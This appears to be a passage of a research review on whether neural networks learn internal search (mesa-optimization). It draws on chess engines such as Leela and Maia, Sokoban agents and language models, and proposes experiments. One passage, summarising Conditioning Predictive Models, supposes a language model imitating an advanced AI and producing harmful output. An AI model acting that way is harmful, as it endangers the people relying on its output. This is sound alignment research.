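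This comes close to the fourth step of the ladder. It suggests that the score of each first move depends on what would follow it, and that the network then gives more probability to the move with the higher score. The rise in the other move's probability is weaker evidence, because the probabilities have to add up to one. If patching lowers one move's score, the other's probability rises automatically, even if the network never relates the two lines. That would not rule out search, however, because a chess program that scores its options separately and picks the best one also compares them only at the end.

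Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found more signs of moves being evaluated separately in BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network. They trained substitute layers to reproduce the network's computation with interpretable features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude, and traced which features affected the probability of each candidate move. The pathways for different moves ran largely in parallel, which fits a network that calculates each move's score from its own start and end squares.

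Lin and colleagues examined one position in which White can checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move 28.8%, a pawn capture 35.8% and another queen move 26.1%. They traced its failure to favor the checkmate to features that overestimated a defensive concern about White's pawn on g2. The network seems to have weighed the moves using several considerations of different quality, instead of checking whether one of them ended the game, which one step of reliable look-ahead would have shown.

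### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues systematically studied such mistakes in the network that Jenner and colleagues had examined. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which feeds an earlier layer's activations directly into the output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

These truncated networks played against each other. Their ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle of the network, hardly changed for several layers, then climbed steeply to 2,268 for the full network. The steep climb starts at about the depth where Jenner and colleagues saw information about the third move reach the first move's square. This is consistent with look-ahead being important to the network's strength, though other computations in these layers could also explain the rise.

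The lens also showed that the network often finds the winning move in a middle layer but then outputs a different one. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, 45.6% of which end in checkmate. They used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues but kept the puzzles that the network gets wrong. With the original filters, they counted 23,601 puzzles that the network solves, so forgetting is not rare.

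They repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and the head in layer 12 again carried information from it to the first move. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The original study kept only puzzles that the network solved, and these results remove the worry that it found look-ahead only because of that selection.

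Sandmann and colleagues argue that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. They measured king safety and threats with an older version of Stockfish and found that the late layers increasingly favor safer moves. When they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

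On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share that the network solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference for safety is therefore a useful heuristic that sometimes does harm. Much of this network's play seems to depend on whether look-ahead or heuristics prevail, and finding look-ahead in the network isn't enough to predict which will.

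These puzzles also test how well training transferred the results of search. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the resulting target placed 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. The loss would have penalized the network's answer heavily, but these positions probably never occurred in training. The network had learned a preference that suited its training games and applied it to positions where search would have rejected it.

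### Networks trained without tree search

Leela shows that a network can learn look-ahead when its training targets come from search, but not whether it would have learned more or less look-ahead without those targets. A proper control would be a similar network trained without search.

The best-known searchless chess network is not such a control, because its training labels came from a search-based engine. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict how good each move is. Their largest networks reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without searching during play. To produce the labels, Stockfish 16 evaluated 530 million positions and 15 billion moves, which would have taken a single computer process about 8,864 days. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes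 the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer.

The distillation can work well enough that one forward pass matches hundreds of search simulations on chess puzzles. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeated the training with a different loss function and tested the networks on 10,000 puzzles. The original 270-million-parameter network had already beaten a version of AlphaZero that used no search, and the new loss closed the gap to AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move. Jenner and colleagues note that Ruoss's network resembles Leela's in architecture and strength and suggest that it may also have learned to look ahead, but they did not examine it.

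Boige and colleagues came closer to a real control with a method called approximate value iteration, or AVI. Its network has only a value output. When the program meets a position $s$ in self-play, it tries each legal move once and computes the training target

$$y(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) - V(s_a)\right],$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, $R$ is the game's result if the move ends it and zero otherwise, and discounting of later results is left out. The minus sign is there because a position that is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The program looks one move ahead and builds no tree.

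The network still learns about distant consequences, one step at a time. A position one move from victory can get the right value in the first round of training, a position one move earlier in the next round, and so on. If the program could update every position exactly, a game of at most $h$ moves would need at most $h$ rounds. Training does the look-ahead in advance and stores the results in the weights. In the 2019 argument, this is the alternative to run-time search.

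Boige and colleagues compared AVI with their own implementation of AlphaZero on Connect Four and on seven-by-seven Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. Both methods used the same main network and the same number of training examples and updates. AVI learned more accurate values in both games. Running more simulations during training made AlphaZero's values more accurate, but even with 512 simulations they were less accurate than AVI's.

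The two programs played each other, with AlphaZero running 512 simulations per move and AVI evaluating at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. On a scale from −1 for losing every game to 1 for winning every game, AVI scored −0.09 in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. In two larger games, Othello and nine-by-nine Go, AVI did less well against MiniZero, an independent AlphaZero-style program running 200 simulations per move. MiniZero played better when its search used AVI's values instead of its own.

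AVI is close to the DQN agent that Hubinger and colleagues imagined, and it shows that learning values directly can produce strong play in moderately sized games. It does not settle their conjecture about chess, because Boige and colleagues did not test chess or full-sized Go. Connect Four and small Hex are much smaller games, with about $10^{12}$ and $10^{22}$ positions. Boige and colleagues also measured only play and values, so their results don't show whether an AVI network searches internally or has learned excellent heuristics for judging positions.

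| System | Search that produced the training targets | Search during play | Planning inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela's policy network | MCTS by an earlier network | None | Look-ahead in selected puzzles, signs of competing lines |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | Stockfish | None | Not examined |
| Boige and colleagues' AVI | One move ahead | One move ahead | Not examined |
| Sokoban agent (DRC) | None | None | Causal plans, some competing routes |

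The Sokoban agent learned to plan from reward alone, so a network does not need search-based targets to learn planning. But the agent and Leela play different games and are different kinds of network, so comparing them can't show how much the targets contribute.

DeepMind's MuZero works like AlphaZero but has to learn the model of the game that its search uses. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) reports experiments that removed or changed parts of MuZero. In most environments, search helped mainly by producing targets for the policy and more informative training data. Shallow, simple planning often did as well as complex planning. When the trained agent faced new situations, searching during play improved its results only slightly, and only if the learned model was very accurate.

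By the end of training in those environments, the network had learned most of what search could offer. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated reasoning, in which case heuristics would be enough to capture what the search found. Heuristics are less adequate in chess, where AlphaZero plays better with search than without it.

### Planners with built-in structure

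Some researchers have built a planning algorithm into the network and trained the combination from reward. This matches the 2019 argument much better than AlphaZero does, because training scores only the combined result. Hubinger and colleagues mention one such network, TreeQN, as an example of an optimizer by design.

Guez and colleagues compared three networks of this type with their DRC on Sokoban. The structure in each one imitates a different planning method:

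| Network | Built-in structure | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2A | Simulates sequences of future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC, a relative of TreeQN | Builds a tree of possible futures | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Spreads values across a map, as in value iteration | 12% | 56% |
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |

The generic network learned faster and ended far ahead. The I2A result may understate how well that design can perform, since its developers originally reported 90%. Guez and colleagues attribute their lower figure to differences in training, such as the original version's use of newly generated levels instead of a fixed set.

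Built-in structure did help when it suited the task. In a simple game of navigating a 32-by-32 grid with obstacles, VIN solved 80% of the levels after one million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC and 3% for a plain convolutional network. After ten million steps, the DRC reached 99% and VIN 97%. VIN's structure represents movement from one square to the next, which is all this game requires. In Sokoban the boxes move as well, so the player's best route depends on much more than the player's position.

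The comparison shows that a built-in planner can work much worse than one the network learns. Guez and colleagues measured only the share of levels solved, so they didn't test whether the built-in planners reduced learned search. A network with an unsuitable planner might have learned a better one in its remaining layers, but the low scores of ATreeC and VIN suggest that these networks didn't learn a very effective one.

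### Separate effects in training and at play

When search produces the training targets, the evidence goes against the simple form of the prediction. Leela's network learned to represent future moves even though its developers trained it on the output of a powerful hand-written search and meant it to run inside one. This is probably because its loss compares the network's own answer with the search's. It is unknown whether such targets lead to more look-ahead than other training methods do. Researchers could test this with Boige and colleagues' setup by replacing its network with a transformer that has separate activations for each square. They could then train one copy with MCTS and another with AVI, choose versions that play equally well without search, and repeat the patching tests on both.

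Search that developers add only after training cannot change what the network has learned, but it can hide the network's weaknesses. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's full engine recovers the forgotten puzzles if it searches long enough. The network's own look-ahead also remains useful inside a search. In the earlier example, when a winning move's probability rose from 1% to 10%, the search first tried it at about the 15th simulation instead of about the 440th. A developer who wants a faster engine therefore has a reason to train a network that calculates well on its own.

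The prediction is most plausible when the built-in search runs during training and the loss depends only on the resulting moves. Researchers could test it by giving a Sokoban network a correct hand-written planner that looks 0, 2, 5 or 20 moves ahead and rewarding the network for solved levels. If Hubinger and colleagues are right, the routes the network computes itself should become shorter, or disappear, as the planner looks further ahead.

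## Predicting humans as a route to learned optimization

Leela's developers trained its network to predict what a search would choose. Other chess networks learn to predict what people would choose, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that predicting people could also lead a network to search. Their argument has three premises:

1. People often act as optimizers. They compare options and pick one that serves their goals.
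2. A network that reasons about people will therefore probably reason about optimization.
3. A network that can reason about optimization can probably use the same machinery to optimize.

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that tasks which benefit from modeling people are more likely to produce mesa-optimizers. They extend the argument to tasks that don't appear to involve people. If people produced the training data, a model of people provides a good first estimate of what the data will contain. This covers language models, which train on text that people wrote.

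The 2019 paper says little about mesa-optimizers that arise from predicting humans. It focuses on reinforcement learning, and the only other kind of training it names as a plausible source of mesa-optimizers is that of generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks that train against each other. The first commenter on the forum version pointed out that it leaves out mesa-optimizers that arise in supervised learning, and suggested adding that a predictor trained on diverse enough data could become one.

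Hubinger and colleagues also mention a more direct route. Predicting a person might require "instantiating a process similar to human judgment", with internal motives for preferring one decision to another. A network that did this would already be optimizing each time it made a prediction, and would not have to reuse anything.

### How much search a prediction needs

People compare options in some situations and act on habit in others. Psychologists have long disagreed about how much chess players rely on each. According to *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon traced the masters' advantage to perception. By contrast, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden et al., 2023) found that players plan further ahead as they become more expert.

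A predictor also has to get people's mistakes right, so knowing the best move helps only if the player is likely to find it. Suppose that a position contains a winning move that only calculation reveals. A predictor that cannot calculate gives this move a probability $b$, while players of a certain rating find it with probability $q$. A predictor that can calculate, and knows how often such players find these moves, saves on average

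$$q\log_2\frac{q}{b} + (1-q)\log_2\frac{1-q}{1-b}$$

bits of loss. Let $b$ be 5%. If beginners find the move 10% of the time, calculating saves 0.03 bits. If experts find it 80% of the time, calculating saves 2.75 bits, about 90 times as much. These figures are invented, but they suggest that most of the pressure to learn search should come from data about strong players.

### Three things a predictor could learn

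Let $h$ be what the network has seen of a person so far, $s$ the current situation and $a$ the person's next action. One way to predict the action is to consider what the person might be like:

$$P(a \mid s, h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h)\,P(a \mid s, z),$$

where $z$ stands for the person's skill, goals and beliefs. A network might estimate the left-hand side directly from patterns in the data, without representing $z$. It might infer $z$ and then apply stored rules about how such people act. Or it might infer $z$ and work out the action by comparing options as that person would. Only the last of these is learned search.

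| What the network learns | Example in chess | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Surface regularities | Certain moves often follow each other | Predictions fail when a familiar sequence of moves occurs on an unfamiliar board |
| A model of the person | This player is rated about 1200 and likes to attack | Changing the representation of the player changes predictions in many positions, in the way a different player would act |
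| A process that chooses as the person would | Two candidate moves and the likely reply to each | Changing the represented reply changes the predicted move |

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) predicts moves from surface regularities in the game record. It has a separate model for each group of players of similar skill, and each model uses at most the last four tokens of the record. The models don't represent the board and sometimes predict illegal moves.

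Similarity to human behavior usually can't show how a network predicts people. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams that combine chess players, reports that a network trained to imitate people shares most of the human biases the study examined, including a preference for captures and checks. A network could get this preference from move frequencies, from a stored description of typical players, or from a search that looks at captures first.

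### Adding search to a predictor of human moves

The best-known networks for predicting human chess moves are the Maia family, which began with *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Each network adapts AlphaZero's design and was trained to predict the moves of players in one rating range. Their lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. No version of Stockfish or Leela tested in the paper exceeded 46% at any human skill level.

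The researchers left out tree search because it made their predictions of the players' moves worse, probably by finding good moves that the players miss. The search they tried was designed to win, so this result doesn't rule out that people search, or that a network could learn to search as badly as they do.

Allie, a later network, uses a more human kind of search. According to Carlson, the network has three outputs, which predict the player's move, how long the player will think, and the result of the game. The program then runs Monte Carlo tree search guided by these outputs, with more simulations when it expects a person to think longer. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Allie matches 55.9% of human moves with this search and 55.7% without it, each with an uncertainty of 0.1 points.

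Monroe and colleagues also introduced Maia-3, which matches 57.1% of human moves without search and has 79 million parameters, compared with Allie's 355 million. Its predictions improved substantially when its input included the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but including 31 brought no significant further gain. The best move in chess hardly depends on how the position arose, so much of the improvement presumably comes from information about the players. Monroe and colleagues mention that players form plans and reveal weaknesses. A plan already under way for several moves would be visible in the earlier positions, but so would simpler clues, such as which side of the board a player has been concentrating on.

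Search improves predictions more for the strongest players. Carlson kept the weights of a smaller Maia-3 with 23 million parameters fixed and took its 16 most probable moves in each position. Stockfish evaluated these moves, and a small added network used the evaluations to adjust their probabilities. The table shows how much this reduced the prediction loss on human games.

| Player's rating | Reduction in loss | Positions with Stockfish evaluations |
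|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | Only those from slower "rapid" games |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | Only those from rapid games |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | Only those from rapid games |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | All |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | All |
| Above 3000 | 21.9% | All |

The jump at 2800 occurs where evaluations became available for every position, so the top three rows are weak evidence about whether search would help predict those players. This confound does not affect the increase from 4.3% to 21.9%. Carlson trained versions with and without the evaluations on the same data, and attributes the improvement above 2800 to the evaluations. He observed the same general pattern in Go.

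The gain was largest, at 41%, in positions where Maia-3's first choice would have lost to a tactical reply and the person avoided that move. These players evidently saw the reply, and Maia-3 did not give it enough weight. So even a very good predictor of human moves has not learned to calculate as reliably as the people it predicts, although doing so would lower its loss. Part of the gain may have a simpler cause. Carlson notes that Maia-3's way of representing ratings becomes unreliable at this level, which leaves more errors to correct.

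Carlson also found that 76% to 98% of the raw positions from players rated above 3000 came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the website's rules. He removed those positions. A network trained on these players' unfiltered games would mostly learn to predict programs that search, rather than people.

### What the skill setting changes inside Maia

If a network predicted people by running a decision process like theirs, asking it to predict a stronger player should change that process. Researchers can test this with the newer Maia networks, which take the player's rating as an input, by changing the rating while keeping the board and the weights the same.

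*Maia-2* (2024) introduced a single network for all skill levels. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which this network predicts a serious mistake at its lowest skill setting and the best move at higher ones. They wanted to know whether the network represents less about the board when it predicts a weak player.

Probes trained to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king, were about 96% accurate on average. A typical probe's accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 skill settings, and probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others. The network therefore seems to compute nearly the same description of the board whether it is predicting a beginner or an expert.

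Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns this description into move probabilities and contains 8.2% of the network's parameters. They trained a separate version for each concept. On positions held out from training, the network's accuracy at choosing the best move at the lowest skill settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Without retraining, strengthening internal features linked to the relevant concept raised accuracy to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features.

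These results suggest that Maia-2 predicts a weak player's moves by detecting what is on the board accurately and then using that information differently than it would for a strong player. A person rated 1000 presumably does not notice everything and then disregard it, so the network can reproduce the player's choices without reproducing how the player arrived at them. The experiment does not show whether the network searches. The 172 concepts describe the current position, not future moves, and a final layer that picks the best move could be using the result of either an earlier look-ahead or very good pattern recognition.

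Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, looked for changes in where Maia-3 does its work. The version he studied has eight layers with 16 attention heads each. He removed each head in turn and measured how much the network's score for a particular move changed. If $m_\ell$ is the total change, ignoring its direction, from the heads in layer $\ell$, the average depth of the computation is

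$$\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}.$$

Litman raised the rating input from 700 to 2500 and measured this depth for forks, moves that attack two pieces at once. The average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen, and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for similar forks by other pieces. This could mean that the network looks further ahead when it predicts stronger players, and Litman notes that the increase is in the same direction as van Opheusden and colleagues' result about people.

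His other results count against that reading. Quiet moves and blunders also shifted to deeper layers, although by less than forks. For several kinds of puzzle, he measured how much more the solution shifted than the best other move in the same position. If the shift reflected longer look-ahead, a checkmate in three moves should have shifted more than a checkmate in one. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The type of move predicted the shift better than the number of moves to look ahead did.

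Litman had earlier examined a single head in a 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, in the forum post *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (2026). Removing the head lowered the scores of knight forks by 2.78 on average and hardly affected those of pawn forks. It also raised the scores of knight moves that neither help the position nor threaten anything, almost three times as much as it did for bad moves that do threaten something. He compares the head to the way chess masters, in de Groot's account, quickly and intuitively dismiss bad moves. If the comparison holds, the network has learned a human skill that doesn't involve search.

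### The missing look-ahead test

Nobody seems to have tested whether a network trained to predict human moves uses look-ahead. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretability results preliminary and leave the role of planning to deeper analysis.

The test would be fairly easy, because Jenner and colleagues designed theirs for a network that represents each square separately, as Maia-3 does. Monroe and colleagues trained networks with the same design, some on human moves and others on the output of Leela's search. Researchers could train two networks of equal size in this way, choose puzzles that both solve, and patch the activations for the square where the player's second move would land. If predicting people leads to search, the human-trained network should show look-ahead when its rating input is high. If it imitates people's planning and not just their choices, it should show less look-ahead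 at low ratings.

To separate the effect of human data from the effect of good play, the researchers could train another network on games by an equally strong program that uses fixed rules and no search. If this network looked ahead as much as the human-trained one, the usefulness of look-ahead in chess would explain the result, and the fact that people optimize would not matter.

### Language models trained on game records

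Maia receives the position as input. A language model given only the list of moves has to infer where the pieces are, and may also have to infer who is playing.

Adam Karvonen studied a language model that plays chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), the model was given no prior knowledge of chess and was trained on 16 million human games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that a 50-million-parameter language model of this kind makes legal moves 99.8% of the time and plays at a rating of about 1300.

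Karvonen's probes read the position of the pieces from the model's activations, and editing this internal board changed the moves the model played. The model also represented the players' skill, which helps it predict the next move because strong and weak players choose different moves. Karvonen derived a direction for skill and added it to the activations, which raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times. This is good evidence that the model had learned a model of the person, the $z$ in the formula above, since nothing in the training labeled the players as strong or weak.

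The representation of the board is weaker evidence for the human-modeling argument, because a network needs to track the board to predict legal moves whether or not the players are optimizing. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* also describes a language model with the same architecture, trained on 20 million Othello games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. No player in these games was pursuing a goal, but the model still learned to represent the board.

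Such models can also play better than the people whose games they learned from. Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers on games by players below a certain rating. The models limited to ratings of 1000 and 1300 could play above those limits, while the model limited to 1500 could not. It would be easy to take this as a sign that the models had learned to search for better moves, but Zhang and colleagues explain it by the way they sampled the moves. They raised each probability to a power and rescaled the results:

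$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} p(a')^{1/\tau}}.$$

A temperature $\tau$ below 1 favors the most common choices. Suppose that weak players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose equally among six bad moves. A model that predicts them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 40%. With $\tau = 0.5$, it plays that move $0.16/0.22$, or 73%, of the time, and as $\tau$ approaches zero it always plays it. The players' mistakes are spread over several moves, so each mistake is less common than the best move. A model can therefore beat every player it learned from without comparing any lines of play.

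### Writers, characters and predictors

Jacob Andreas argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a language model has no single set of beliefs and goals, because its training text comes from many writers who contradict each other. But a writer's beliefs and goals affect what comes next in the text, so a model can predict it better by inferring them from the text so far. He gives the example of a network trained on product reviews that developed a single unit for whether the reviewer liked the product.

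This argument gives the second premise some support, because a network does need information about a writer's goals to predict what they will write. But this does not mean the network works out how to achieve those goals. A model that infers that a reviewer is angry will predict complaints because angry reviews contain complaints, without considering which complaint is most likely to get a refund.

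Researchers have since found representations of characters in large models that people use as assistants. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had models answer the same questions under opposite instructions, for instance to be malicious or to be helpful. They subtracted the average activations in one case from those in the other to get a direction for the trait. Adding this direction to a model's activations as it ran strengthened the trait in its answers. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of several models playing many characters. The main direction along which the characters differed measured how much they resembled the usual helpful assistant, and moving a model away from the assistant along this direction made it more willing to adopt other identities.

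These studies support the idea that a language model represents the person or character who is speaking, and that this representation affects what the model writes. They concern traits and style, so they don't show how the model produces a character's decisions. A "malicious" direction could make harmful sentences more probable one word at a time, or it could supply a goal that the network uses to rank several plans. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to give a character a choice that involves several steps, find representations of at least two plans in the network, and check whether changing the character's goal reverses their ranking.

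Evan Hubinger returned to the subject with Adam Jermyn and others in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They consider how people could use a language model safely if it is best understood as a predictor of the world. On this view, a prompt works like an observation, and the model predicts what would follow. They warn that such a model may predict AI systems as well as people. If a prompt calls for work beyond human ability, the most probable author may be an advanced AI, and the model would then produce what that AI would write, including anything harmful.

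The distinction between a predictor and what it predicts complicates the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. If a network generates and compares plans for a character, it contains a search and an objective, so it meets the definition for as long as the prompt lasts. With a different prompt, the objective would change or disappear. The 2019 paper describes a network's objective as something that training put there, and does not discuss objectives that depend on the prompt.

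### Centaur and human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) created Centaur by fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict individual choices in psychology experiments, using data on more than ten million choices from 160 experiments. This tests the prediction of human decisions more directly than ordinary text does. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than existing psychological models did, and it also did well on modified versions of the tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues present it as a foundation model of human cognition.

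Critics objected to the word "cognition". *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behavior but not cognition, since it proposes no mechanism for how people make choices and the same method could fit data from any domain. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system with human-like thought processes and one without them could score the same, because the comparison relies mostly on matching outputs.

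The same objection applies to using Centaur as evidence for learned optimization. In many of the experiments, people chose between options with different payoffs, so they were often optimizing. Centaur could predict their choices by estimating and comparing the payoffs, or by recognizing typical sequences of choices. Its good results on modified tasks are evidence against simple memorization, but they do not show which method Centaur uses.

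A behavioral test could at least show whether the model uses the participant's goal. Researchers could describe an experiment in which participants are paid for losing points instead of winning them, and see whether the predicted choices reverse. Even if they do, the model might have learned a rule for this case, such as choosing the option that has earned fewer points. To show that it compares the options as a person would, researchers would have to find the model's internal estimates of each option's payoff and test whether changing them changes its predictions.

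### Whether modeling carries over to acting

The remaining premise, that a network can use its machinery for reasoning about optimizers to make its own choices, has the least evidence. Testing it requires defining what counts as the network's own choice. Maia makes no choices of its own, because it only predicts people's moves and the results of their games. The same is true of a language model that has only been pretrained. Later training with instructions or rewards gives a model a standard way of acting, so reuse could occur in models trained this way.

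Maia-2 comes closest to demonstrating that the step is possible. After Jiao and colleagues retrained a single layer, the network could produce strong moves from the internal states it uses to predict beginners. A network built for prediction can therefore contain abilities that a small change puts to another use. But Maia-2 already displayed these abilities when it predicted strong players, and they may not involve search. Jiao and colleagues also found that a layer retrained for one concept lost much of its advantage on others, whereas a general mechanism for optimizing should work across concepts.

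The evidence from language models is indirect. Instruction-tuned models planned their rhymes better than base models of the same size, but instruction tuning may simply have made them better at writing verse. If reasoning models learned to backtrack in their text by imitating people, that would be a case of human modeling leading to search, although the search would take place in the text the model writes.

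Chess would again allow a controlled experiment. Researchers could pretrain identical networks on different sets of games:

- games by people;
- games by a program that searches;
- games by a program of similar strength that follows fixed rules;
- games of random legal moves.

They could then train every network to win by reinforcement learning, without tree search, and compare look-ahead among versions that play equally well. If the human-modeling argument is right, the networks that learned from people or from the searching program should show more look-ahead than the other two. If human data has a special effect, the network that learned from people should also differ from the one that learned from the searching program.

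To show that a network reuses the same machinery, the researchers would first need to find the attention heads that carry information about future moves when the pretrained network predicts a strong player's moves. After reinforcement learning, they would need to disable those heads while the network plays for itself. If the network lost its ability to look ahead but kept its other abilities, it would be choosing its own moves with machinery it first learned for predicting another player's.
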